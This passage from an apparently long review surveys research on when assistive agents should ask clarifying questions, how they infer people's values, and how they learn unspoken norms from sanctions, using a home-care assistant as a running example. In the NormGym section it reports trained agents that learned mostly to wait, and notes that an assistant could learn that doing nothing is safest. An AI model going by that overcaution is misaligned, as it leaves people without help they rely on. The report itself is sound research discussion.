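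Shaikh makes the related point that waiting for more evidence can help, even though the evidence will on average leave a correct belief unchanged. Good and bad news balance out, but the agent will act differently depending on which arrives. His experiment does little to show how much waiting helps. It used two models that write code and kept the handover threshold constant, so it did not test the full calculation of when to wait.

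An agent can sometimes act and be corrected instead of asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that also estimates what an agent would learn from being corrected after it acts. In one experiment, agents answered ambiguous questions, and in some runs a simulated user could correct wrong answers. With a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of clarifying questions and corrections fell when corrections were possible.

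This works when a correction can undo the mistake. If the assistant tells the father the wrong time for the nurse's visit, he can correct it, but he can't make his daughter forget a message she has read. The assistant could ask him first by showing him a draft of the message, which would protect his privacy.

### How well the calculation works in practice

Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate each part of the formula. It assigns probabilities to what the user might want, drafts several questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and predicts how likely each answer is. For each possible answer, it then revises its probabilities and estimates the value of the best action. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

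The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash in four domains. The agents guessed an animal from a list of 100, diagnosed one of 15 conditions, predicted which of three flights a user would choose, and shopped online from requests that the researchers had made less detailed. The researchers compared it with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model reached a confidence threshold. They tried several values for the number of questions and the threshold.

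Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show it behind in at least five comparisons. Three of those gaps are small. The other two occurred with Gemini on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, when the penalty for each question was high. With a penalty of 0.10 per question, the method scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

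If the agent's estimates are accurate, the rule should on average never do worse than asking nothing, because the agent asks only when it expects a net gain. The loss at 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help, though chance may have contributed. The method did much better at moderate costs. At 0.05, it scored 5.01 on the same tasks, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative, and no one had to tune a threshold.

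Dong and colleagues report no human participants. The diagnosis task used real conversations between doctors and patients, but the researchers set the penalty for asking a question, so the experiments do not measure how much the questions would bother anyone.

REVOIR's household test is closer to the father's home. An agent cooks meals in a simulated kitchen for users, also simulated, who have hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences of users it had not seen before. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Some of REVOIR's advantage came from the examples. Without them, it satisfied 49.5 per cent, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions.

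An alternative is to train a model to ask well, so that it needn't calculate anything when it is in use. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) does this with CIGAsk, which adds two rewards to the one for a correct final answer. The first grows with how much the user's reply to a question raises the probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a frozen copy of the model. The second adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one.

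On questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. The same base model scored 0.581 after ordinary fine-tuning, which left it never asking questions. CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87 per cent of ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of clear ones. When trained without the reward for asking at the right time, it asked on only 17 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When trained without the reward for useful questions, it still asked on most of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

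Only 16 per cent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, and the model asks about 26 per cent of the clear ones. If the test set has the same share of ambiguous requests, then out of 1,000 requests the model asks about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions are unnecessary. With the same method, a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, asked about 81 per cent of ambiguous requests and only 3 per cent of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is hard to tell how much these figures would vary between runs.

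CIGAsk also doesn't factor stakes into whether to ask, since the penalty for staying silent is 0.3 whether a mistake would be trivial or grave. Its training depends on annotators who know the correct answer and can label each request as ambiguous or clear. They usually can for a financial table, but for the father's privacy somebody would have to decide the correct answer in advance, which the designers wanted to leave open.

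GPT-4o played the user in training, but real people may give less complete answers. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play someone who knows the missing facts. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated user. Results from simulated users may therefore overstate how much an agent learns from each reply, and so may any calculation that treats people's answers as complete.

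### Where do the utilities come from?

To work out whether it should ask about a person's values, an agent seems to need to know those values already. The worked example started from a value of −10 for an unwanted message, which somebody had to supply. The formula can handle doubt about attribution, because the agent can give one probability to the message invading the father's privacy and another to it being harmless. But the agent also needs to know how bad an invasion would be for this particular man, on the same scale as his safety, and it is unlikely to know that if it isn't sure what counts as privacy for him.

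The experiments avoid this difficulty by setting the stakes in advance. Dong and colleagues awarded 1 point for getting an animal right and 10 for getting a diagnosis right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that costs are fixed and known, but say that in practice they may be uncertain or depend on the context.

One reply is that rough bounds are often enough. If the harm of an unwanted message is x and the other numbers stay the same, asking the father beats telling the daughter at once when x is above about 2.3, and beats calling the nurse when x is below about 29. The assistant therefore needs to know only that the harm is within this range, whose top is more than twelve times its bottom, and not that it is exactly 10. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) develops a similar idea for planning. It identifies cases in which an agent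 can rule out a plan from partial knowledge of someone's utilities, and so ask for more detail only where it matters.

Bounds help less when the best choice changes within the plausible range. They also reflect a designer's idea of a typical case. If a man's daughter is trying to have him declared unfit to live alone, news of a missed tablet could harm him far more than the designer's upper bound allows.

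A second reply is to treat the utilities as uncertain too, by giving probabilities to different values. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 18. The average is still 10, so asking whether the father agreed is still worth 3.0, provided his answer reveals nothing about the size of the harm. The assistant can now also value a question about the harm itself. It would tell the daughter if it learned that the harm was 2, for an expected utility of 2.2, and keep quiet if it learned that the harm was 18, for −1.4. The average is 0.4, so asking "How much would you mind?" is worth 0.6, far less than asking about the agreement. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes a method for choosing questions about a user's utilities in this way, weighing the burden of each question against the better decision it may lead to.

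This reply removes the apparent circularity, since the agent can start from a guess about people in general and refine it, but the agent still needs that initial guess. *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013) proposes estimating it from the utilities of many people, which also helps to identify a user whose preferences are unusual. However, the agent has to ask some questions before it can tell that a user is unusual, and if the initial guess leaves out preferences like that user's, the agent may judge those questions not worth asking.

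The agent also needs some assumption about how values combine. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that without one, the amount of information needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. This result is for the worst case and for an exactly optimal choice for just two people, so an agent that settles for a good choice may need much less. The paper then assumes linear utilities, in which each objective adds to the total at a fixed rate. That makes the problem manageable, but the father may care a lot about privacy when the news is about his bladder and hardly at all when it is about his crossword. A linear model can represent this only if somebody has already separated the two kinds of privacy.

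*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) proposes setting a tolerable error rate instead of a numerical penalty for each mistake. The agent seeks help as rarely as possible while limiting how often it acts alone when help would have improved the result. Designers may find it easier to say "no more than one case in a hundred" than to put a number on the harm of an invasion of privacy. But a single rate treats small and large mistakes alike, so designers would need different rates for different kinds of case to distinguish them. Someone also has to judge whether help would have improved the result. In the father's home, that may mean asking him afterwards whether he would rather have been asked.

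## What can an agent learn about values by questioning people?

An agent that has decided it is worth asking people a question must still choose what to ask. It could instead infer their values from what they do, but that may have several explanations. For example, the father has never mentioned a missed tablet to his daughter. He may be guarding his privacy, or following a norm that parents don't burden their children, or he may think a missed tablet isn't news. His silence fits all of these, but only the first is a reason to think that the message would invade his privacy.

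### Why watching is not enough

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, measured this ambiguity in the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, demands a share of a sum of money, in this case 1,000 units. The other player accepts or rejects the split, and after a rejection both get nothing. The researchers simulated proposers who cared about wealth and fairness and also picked up a norm from other players' replies. Each proposer's demand was

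demand = w × (the demand that suits its values) + (1 − w) × (the demand that suits the norm)

where w is the weight it gives to its own values. The norm lay midway between the lowest demand it had seen rejected and the highest it had seen accepted.

Suppose a proposer demands 600. Its values may favour 600, and it may ignore the norm. Or it may give equal weight to its values, which favour an even split of 500, and to a norm of 700. Nobody can tell from one demand which kind of proposer it is. But if a rejection lowers the norm to 600, the first kind will demand 600 again and the second will demand 550.

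Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had a program watch the proposers and search 19,392 combinations of settings for the best fit. After one to four rounds, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well. After ten rounds, in 57.4 per cent of cases, the program had narrowed them down to a single combination, and watching for longer raised this only to about 60 per cent.

They then let the program ask questions in two ways. In the first, it took the other player's role, asked the proposer for the next demand, and accepted or rejected it to widen the range of replies the proposer had seen. This raised the share of unique estimates to 86.7 per cent, with an average of 8.2 exchanges. In the second, it asked counterfactual questions, such as what the proposer would have demanded next if the other player had rejected an offer instead of accepting it. This reached 83.5 per cent with only 1.8 exchanges,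 because the program could ask about the most informative past round.

Real people's values would probably be harder to infer. The simulated proposers followed exactly the formula the program used to interpret them, their values never changed, and they could answer any hypothetical question perfectly. The researchers note that a person may find it very hard to imagine a past round going differently.

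The ultimatum study also fixed in advance what each value meant, by defining fairness as an equal split. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that learns these meanings too, in two steps. First, experts compare two courses of action on a single value, for example by judging how much more sustainable one route is than another, and a neural network turns these comparisons into a score for how well any action serves that value, a graded version of the plus and minus marks. A second algorithm then infers from a person's choices how much weight that person gives each value.

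An example from the paper shows why the first step matters. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability can take one of two routes:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver takes the motorway, which is slower but uses less fuel. An observer who knew only which route was better for each value would conclude that the driver puts sustainability first.

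In a simulation based on Shanghai's road network, the method learned the scores almost perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability and 0.67 to efficiency, and the method estimated 0.15 and 0.45. Fast roads in the simulation also saved fuel, so both sets of weights led to the same routes. The estimate still predicted 95 per cent of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. It would do worse in a city where the fast roads wasted fuel.

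The father's safety and his daughter's peace of mind usually go together too, so his past choices may not show which he cares about. The assistant could ask him about a case that affects only one, such as a missed vitamin tablet that would worry her but do him no harm.

The simulations also used far more comparisons than any household would tolerate, with 7,000 pairs of routes in one and 10,000 pairs of action sequences in a second, about firefighters. The researchers prove that far fewer can be enough if someone already knows which features matter and a value's score is a weighted sum of them. With n features, comparisons among n + 1 well-chosen courses of action are enough, which means four routes for the road network.

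Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people roughly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. Two related papers, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), let groups weight values differently but keep one shared meaning for each value. A shared meaning may be reasonable for fuel consumption, but it is less reasonable for privacy, which the father's two children understand differently.

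### Four kinds of question

The home-care assistant could put at least four different questions to the father:

| Question | What a reliable answer settles | How far it carries |
|---|---|---|
| A fact: "Did you agree that I should tell your daughter about missed tablets?" | Which situation the assistant is in | To every missed tablet, until he changes the arrangement |
| A value effect: "Would you feel exposed if she knew?" | The mark for privacy | To similar news for the same person |
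| A priority: "If I can't protect both, does your privacy or your safety come first?" | The ordering of the two values | In principle, to every conflict between them |
| A verdict: "Should I tell her?" | What to do now | Hardly beyond tonight |

The verdict settles tonight's problem fastest, but it teaches the assistant little because it is as ambiguous as an observed choice. Suppose the father says no, and tomorrow the assistant has to decide whether to tell the nurse. If he said no because he keeps his health from his family, telling the nurse may be fine. If he said no because he dislikes any fuss about his tablets, telling her isn't fine. And if he had in fact taken the tablet, just an hour late, there was nothing to tell anyone.

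A priority seems to apply to the widest range of situations, but the agent can't use it without the marks. A ranking also omits how much more one value matters than another, and the example of the driver on the motorway shows that the less important value can still decide the choice. The father may also have a particular case in mind when he answers. By "safety first" he may mean that the assistant should call an ambulance after a fall, and he might be horrified to learn that it also covers a phone call about a vitamin tablet.

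Only the question about a value effect directly concerns attribution. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes a study that used this kind of question. Participants watched an agent in a simple simulated world of apple farmers and judged whether it was acting respectfully, so that a system could learn each person's own definition of respect. In a second study, participants gave a verdict instead, choosing whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve in an unavoidable accident.

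If the assistant can ask only one question, the best choice depends on what it doesn't know. If it isn't sure the father agreed, it should ask about the agreement. If he clearly agreed to "anything medical", it should ask whether a missed tablet counts. If the matter is urgent, it may only have time to ask for a verdict, and it should then record the answer as a decision about tonight's message, not as a general rule about privacy.

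### When words and behaviour disagree

Suppose the father says that he values his privacy above almost everything, and the next morning he tells the postman all about his tablets. He may think of privacy as control over who hears his news, in which case telling the postman himself is consistent with what he said. It would be premature for the assistant to conclude that he didn't mean it or that he slipped.

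*Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a loop that shows users where their actions don't match their stated values. The user first states some values and spells out what they mean in practice. For example, sustainability may mean locally sourced food, and "local" may mean the same region to one user and the same country to another. The software monitors the user's actions and compares them with these values. When it finds a mismatch, it recommends alternatives and invites the user to reflect. The user's decisions feed into the next round.

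They built a mobile app for food shopping to illustrate the loop. Users state which ingredients their diet excludes, rate on a ten-point scale how much they care about things such as organic production or fair trade, and can set limits, such as a maximum travel distance of 1,500 miles. The app scores each product, shows how well past purchases fit the user's values, and searches for products that fit better. The user can then ignore the advice, follow it, or revise the stated values. For example, someone who said they prefer local products but keeps buying wine from Chile might add that this preference doesn't apply to wine.

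This arrangement lets the user say whether the purchase or the description was wrong. It works less well when the user does nothing, since they may have ignored the advice because they disagreed, lacked willpower or had a crying child in the shop. The app is a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often people revise their values or whether the revisions last. In the father's home, recording his conversations with the postman to learn how much he values privacy would already invade it.

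*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a 2020 survey on energy policy for Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one choice in writing. Annotators marked the values in these explanations, and the researchers used the five most frequent, including cost-effectiveness, cooperation and self-determination.

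Liscio and colleagues began with a single table, used for everyone, of the values each policy serves. To estimate a person's ranking of values from choices alone, they gave each value the points the person had put on the policies serving it. They then used the person's written reasons to correct the table for that person. If someone put points on energy storage, which the table linked to cost-effectiveness, but wrote only about cooperation, the method assumed the link was wrong for that person, stopped counting those points towards cost-effectiveness, and estimated the ranking again. However, the correction only removes links, so cooperation still got no credit for the storage policy, even though the person had given it as the reason.

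Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the method that combined choices and explanations matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method based on choices alone. Part of that gap arose because the choices-only method was a weak baseline. The table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so the method ranked that value first, or joint first, for every participant, whatever they chose. Using the explanations alone did almost as well as combining them with choices.

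The researchers also tested a strategy for choosing whom to ask about a conflict. It repeatedly picked the 39 participants whose choices and reasons disagreed most, to check whether a language model had read their explanations correctly. The researchers simulated the checking by looking up the annotators' existing labels, so no participant answered any questions. The strategy did no better than picking people at random. One reason is that it favoured people who had written little. A ranking based on a few words is mostly ties, so it differs greatly from one based on 100 points. An assistant could likewise mistake short answers for inconsistency when questioning someone who says little.

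Liscio and colleagues let reasons override choices because they follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgements come mostly from intuition, in which case the reasons people give may be afterthoughts. The father might say that he doesn't want to worry his daughter when he is really afraid that she will move him into a care home. So the assistant shouldn't automatically favour either his words or his behaviour. It should first check that it understood him, then mention the mismatch and let him say which to go by. Until he does, it should prefer actions it can undo.

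### Exchanging reasons

An agent that asks a single question learns only about what it thought to ask. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) propose in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* that people and AI systems reason together in inquiry dialogues. Either side can make a claim, ask for a reason, or raise a critical question, such as whether a proposed action demotes some other value. Because both sides want to find the best-supported answer, each may also attack its own arguments, unlike in a persuasion dialogue, where each defends its own position.

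One of their examples is a travel assistant that offers a beach holiday in Dubai or Miami. The user picks Miami. From that choice alone, the assistant might infer that the user likes Florida. When it asks why, the user cites an Amnesty International report on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant can then apply the same concern to hotels in other countries.

The exchange builds on Dung's framework of arguments and attacks, in which a claim stands if the argument for it survives the attacks on it. In the father's home, the assistant might argue that telling his daughter would make him safer. He objects that it would invade his privacy. The assistant replies that he agreed to it last month, which defeats the objection and restores the first argument. He answers that he withdrew his agreement last week and told the nurse, which defeats the reply and restores his objection. The decision now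 depends on whether he withdrew his agreement, so the assistant knows to check that with the nurse.

A dialogue can also bring up a value that nobody had listed. If the father is asked why the assistant shouldn't tell his daughter, he might say that she is a nervous driver and would drive over in the dark. His objection is about her safety, and waiting until morning to message her would address it. A yes-or-no question about his privacy would not have revealed his reason or this solution.

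An agent could also point out contradictions in a person's views. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues imagine a user who opposes abortion on the grounds that all humans have a right to life, but who supports the death penalty. When the system points out the conflict, she narrows her principle to exclude people who have killed. It is hard to say whether she has discovered what she believed all along or made up an exception to avoid the contradiction.

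The paper is a research roadmap, and its dialogues are invented. It assumes that both sides are honest and raise every relevant point, which is a lot to expect of someone who is tired at bedtime. The paper stresses that the system should explore a person's views and not persuade. Yet in the same abortion example, the system offers studies that link a woman's right to choose with lower poverty, and selecting evidence can lead someone to a conclusion even if the agent never argues for it.

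### Does the question create the answer?

A more general objection is that people may have no view for the agent to find until somebody asks, and then the wording, the order of the options and the timing all help to shape the view they form. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a deadly disease. Most preferred the certain outcome when the description counted lives saved, but most preferred the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths. Similarly, an agent that asks "Shall I let your daughter know you're all right?" could easily get a different answer from one that asks "Shall I report your missed tablet to your daughter?", even if the message is the same.

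Answers also vary when the substance of a question stays the same. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people which patient should get a kidney. It repeated choices with the same relevant features on ten occasions over two weeks, presented in different orders, and found the answers unstable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also repeated kidney scenarios across sessions. For participants whose answers and underlying decision patterns were both unstable, models trained on their answers made more errors over time. The father may give steadier answers about his own tablets, because he has had years to think about them, while few participants in such surveys have ever had to allocate a kidney.

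The objection applies more strongly to some questions than to others. Whether he agreed last month doesn't depend on how the assistant phrases the question, although his memory of it might. The objection seems strongest for a question about which of two abstract values should take priority, because he has probably never had to rank them.

One reply is that a view formed during questioning can still be the person's own. People often find out what they think by being asked, and a considered answer may deserve more weight than an old habit. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds on this idea. Its system shows people varied examples and guides them through a structured conversation to work out their preferences. A model then learns from the whole exchange. But the designers of the conversation then influence the result.

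The home-care assistant can instead test whether the father's answers are stable by asking about the same message later, with the wording reversed. If he gives the same answer, the assistant can apply it to similar cases. If he doesn't, it should use each answer only for the message he was asked about. *Moral Change or Noise?* points out that different causes of change call for different responses. If he changed his mind after a fall, the new answer should replace the old one, but if he was just tired, it shouldn't. The assistant can usually find out which by asking him what changed.

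If a person refuses permission, the refusal counts even if a gentler wording would have got a yes. A yes that depends on gentle wording is much weaker, because the person might refuse if they saw plainly what they were permitting.

### When someone else answers

Sometimes the person affected can't answer. If the father is confused after an operation, the assistant may have to ask his daughter whether he would mind her knowing. She may be able to report facts reliably, such as what he agreed to when they set up the assistant together. But she can only predict whether he would feel exposed, and she has a personal interest in whether the assistant should tell her, because she wants the news.

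The energy survey suggests that such predictions are hard. The two evaluators knew the survey well and read the same participants' choices and explanations, yet they agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons both judged. These comparisons were harder than average because the researchers had picked pairs of values on which their methods disagreed. The evaluators were also strangers to the participants, whereas a daughter knows far more about her father. But she may be overconfident, especially if he has hidden things from her.

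The assistant can learn more from her by asking for evidence rather than her conclusion. "He told me on Sunday that he doesn't mind" is more useful than "He won't mind", and the assistant can check that statement with him when he recovers. It should store her answer as hers, so that it doesn't later treat the answer as a record of what he wants.

The opposite case is easier to miss. The father can speak for his own privacy, but the decision also affects his daughter. If she has arranged her working week so that she can come round whenever he misses a dose, keeping a missed dose from her harms her in a way he may not know about.

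## How do agents learn local norms from feedback and sanctions?

An agent can't learn every local norm by asking, because people rarely put their norms into words. Suppose the father spends a few weeks in a care home after his operation, and the assistant goes with him. If it asks about the rules, the staff will mention fire doors and visiting hours, but they may not mention that nobody enters a resident's room after eight in the evening, because everyone there has known it for years. The assistant has to work that out from how people behave and how others react.

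### Norm learning as inference

An agent can treat each possible norm as a hypothesis and update its probability with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Let N be the hypothesis that the home has the norm "Do not enter residents' rooms after eight", and suppose the assistant starts with P(N) = 0.2. It assumes that people sanction 80 per cent of violations. It also assumes that they react badly to 2 per cent of permitted acts, perhaps because they are tired. Then a cleaner enters a room at nine and a nurse scolds her:

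P(N | sanction) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.16 / 0.176 ≈ 0.91

The scolding is 40 times as likely if the norm exists, so it raises the odds that the norm exists from 1:4 to 10:1. An entry goes unsanctioned with probability 0.2 if the norm exists and 0.98 if it doesn't, so each unsanctioned entry multiplies the odds by about 0.2. The assistant's belief in the norm falls to 0.67 after one such entry, 0.29 after two, and about 0.08 after three.

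This calculation assumes that somebody saw the three later entries. Care home corridors are quiet at night, and if each entry had a one-in-five chance of being seen, the belief falls only to 0.86.

It also matters who went in. Suppose the assistant considers a second possible norm, which lets nurses enter but nobody else, and the three later entries were all by nurses:

| Hypothesis | At first | After the cleaner's scolding | After three quiet entries by nurses |
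|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may enter after eight | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Only nurses may enter after eight | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| No such norm | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The assistant now learns about an exception from the quiet entries. Without the middle hypothesis, it would have concluded that there was probably no norm and gone in itself. What it learns therefore depends as much on the list of candidate norms as on the evidence, and someone has to supply that list or a way to generate it.

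### Learning from what people avoid

An agent can learn norms even when nobody gets scolded, because people who follow a norm pass up things they would otherwise take. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn this way. They live in a simulated world where they gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent assumes that the others all follow one shared set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests. For each candidate norm, it works out what the others would do if the norm held, and compares this with what they actually do:

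P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) × P(norm)

If an agent that wants apples walks around a patch of them on someone else's land, self-interest doesn't explain the detour. An agent watching this therefore assigns a higher probability to a norm against taking other people's apples.

In one experiment, a newcomer with a list of 68 candidate norms watched three experienced agents that followed five of those norms. After 300 time steps, it had learned 83 per cent of the real norms. A norm counted as learned once its probability reached 0.95. Earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error needed millions of steps.

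However, only 32 per cent of the norms the newcomer learned were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, the figure was 6 per cent. One reason is that the newcomer mistook regularities for rules. For example, it concluded that agents must not move while the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, when regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The method also updated each candidate rule separately, so evidence for one rule counted in full for every similar rule. In the care home, the assistant might conclude that using the lift at night is forbidden, when nobody has had a reason to use it then.

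The newcomer had the opposite problem with a norm that farmers must pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, which was hard, and the newcomer often took failed payments as a sign that no such norm existed. Its confidence in the norm averaged only 0.4 at the end.

Norms that apply to only some agents are also harder to learn, because there are fewer examples to observe. In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties specific to one role disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a novice had only one other agent in its role to watch. The agents also changed which norms they followed every ten steps, so they often abandoned duties halfway through. The father's assistant may be the only robot in the building, in which case it would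 have no other robot there to learn from.

### Feedback as a reward

Much of the earlier work treated feedback as a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximize over time. This approach, called reinforcement learning, doesn't need a list of candidate norms. But the agent has to work out which of its actions led to the reward, which is hard when the reward comes late.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, studied this problem using Robby, a simulated robot that has to buy batteries. They described the shop as an institution, meaning a set of norms together with the roles, actions and objects the norms mention. The norms required Robby to take the batteries and then pay at the till. A program checked whether the robot had fulfilled each norm and sent it the rewards.

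An agent called Robby learned to follow the norms in a shop with three items from a single reward, given only once it had fulfilled every norm. With 13 items, the same method worked in just one of ten trials. When the researchers cut Robby's input from 162 numbers to the 39 relevant to the norms, it worked in almost all of the trials.

Rewarding Robby for each norm as he fulfilled it also helped. The researchers tested this on a harder task, in which he also had to leave through the door after paying. Even with the full input, he now improved steadily, though four million steps were not enough for every trial to succeed. He learned best with both the reduced input and the step-by-step rewards.

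When each norm has its own reward, a robot that breaks the rule about order by paying before it picks up the goods can still collect the other rewards. Tomic and colleagues therefore stopped all further rewards after a violation.

In the care home, an agent can link a nurse's frown at the bedroom door to one action, but a complaint at the end of the week could be about any of several hundred. The comparison is limited because Tomic and colleagues wrote the norms themselves and had a program check them, so Robby learned how to comply with norms it didn't have to identify.

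### Feedback depends on what the learner did before

Human feedback is harder to interpret than a program's rewards. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds, but in the third it took the same safe but roundabout route whatever the person had been told. People rated each step on a scale from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

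The first step of the third round was the same for everyone, but its average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. People seemed to be rating whether the dog had improved, rather than the step itself.

The researchers model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

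A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, Q(s, a) is how well things will go if the learner takes action a in situation s and carries on as usual afterward, and V(s) is how well they will go if it just behaves as usual. Suppose a nurse would score barging into a room at night 0, knocking before going in 5, and staying out 10. Knocking would then earn +5 for an assistant that usually barges in, but −5 for one that usually stays out.

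An assistant that takes her "Well done" to mean that the act is permitted will therefore draw the wrong conclusion. She may only have meant that knocking was better than what it did last night. Praise also tends to fade as a learner improves, and the assistant shouldn't conclude from this that it is now doing something wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as a comment on the learner's current behaviour, and used it to train five behaviours on a real robot.

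So the 80 per cent and 2 per cent in the Bayesian calculation can't stay fixed, because they depend on what the assistant did before and on who is watching. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue more generally that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A strict nurse's silence is better evidence that something is allowed than an easygoing nurse's silence, and both may object less at the end of a double shift. Someone might also give false feedback on purpose.

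### How well current models learn unfamiliar norms

Normative competence is the ability to notice sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust that behaviour. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability by putting a newcomer into a simulated community, such as a café, where six to ten agents move around a grid. The newcomer has an errand with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has a hidden norm. Any agent can break it, but the offender is marked for one step with a red cross that everyone can see and loses 20 points, twice what a completed goal earns.

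The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms so that a model could not recall them from its training data. Each model had 200 steps in the café to learn a norm and could revise its stated belief about it at every step. At least one other agent ignored the norm, so there were always violations to learn from. The model then ran three errands in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, but could no longer revise its stated belief. The shortest route always broke the norm, so a model that went straight to its goals would fail.

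Joint success means reaching both goals without breaking the norm. These are the results for the café:

| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody leaves by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure (11) | Agents move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue goes one step right, then straight back | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
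| Allocation (11) | Each shirt colour has its own exit | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

In unfamiliar places, the overall figures were 51.3, 40.7 and 16.7 per cent. Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café.

Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals, so the errands themselves were not the main difficulty. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not having learned the norm, since its joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm.

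The human score of 88.0 per cent counts only the best result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each one. The researchers chose this measure to show that the tasks were solvable, but it doesn't show how an ordinary person would do.

Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learners, a separate one for each norm, for a million steps each. These agents completed the errand without breaking the norm in 8.0 or 12.7 per cent of tests, depending on the type of network. They spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the café tests they only waited. Without the penalties, one version completed every errand but broke the norm in 93 per cent of them. An assistant that learns only to avoid frowns may likewise learn that doing nothing is safest, leaving the father without his tablets.

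### Learning from one's own violations but not from others'

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and little after that, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

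In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule against moving within six cells of an agent from another group. It kept this belief for 56 steps, during which other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after receiving a penalty itself. Sanctions in NormGym are perfectly reliable, so an agent with this information could have dropped the belief after a single unpunished move. Even if each move had lowered the odds that the rule existed by only a tenth, 173 independent moves would have lowered them by a factor of about 80 million.

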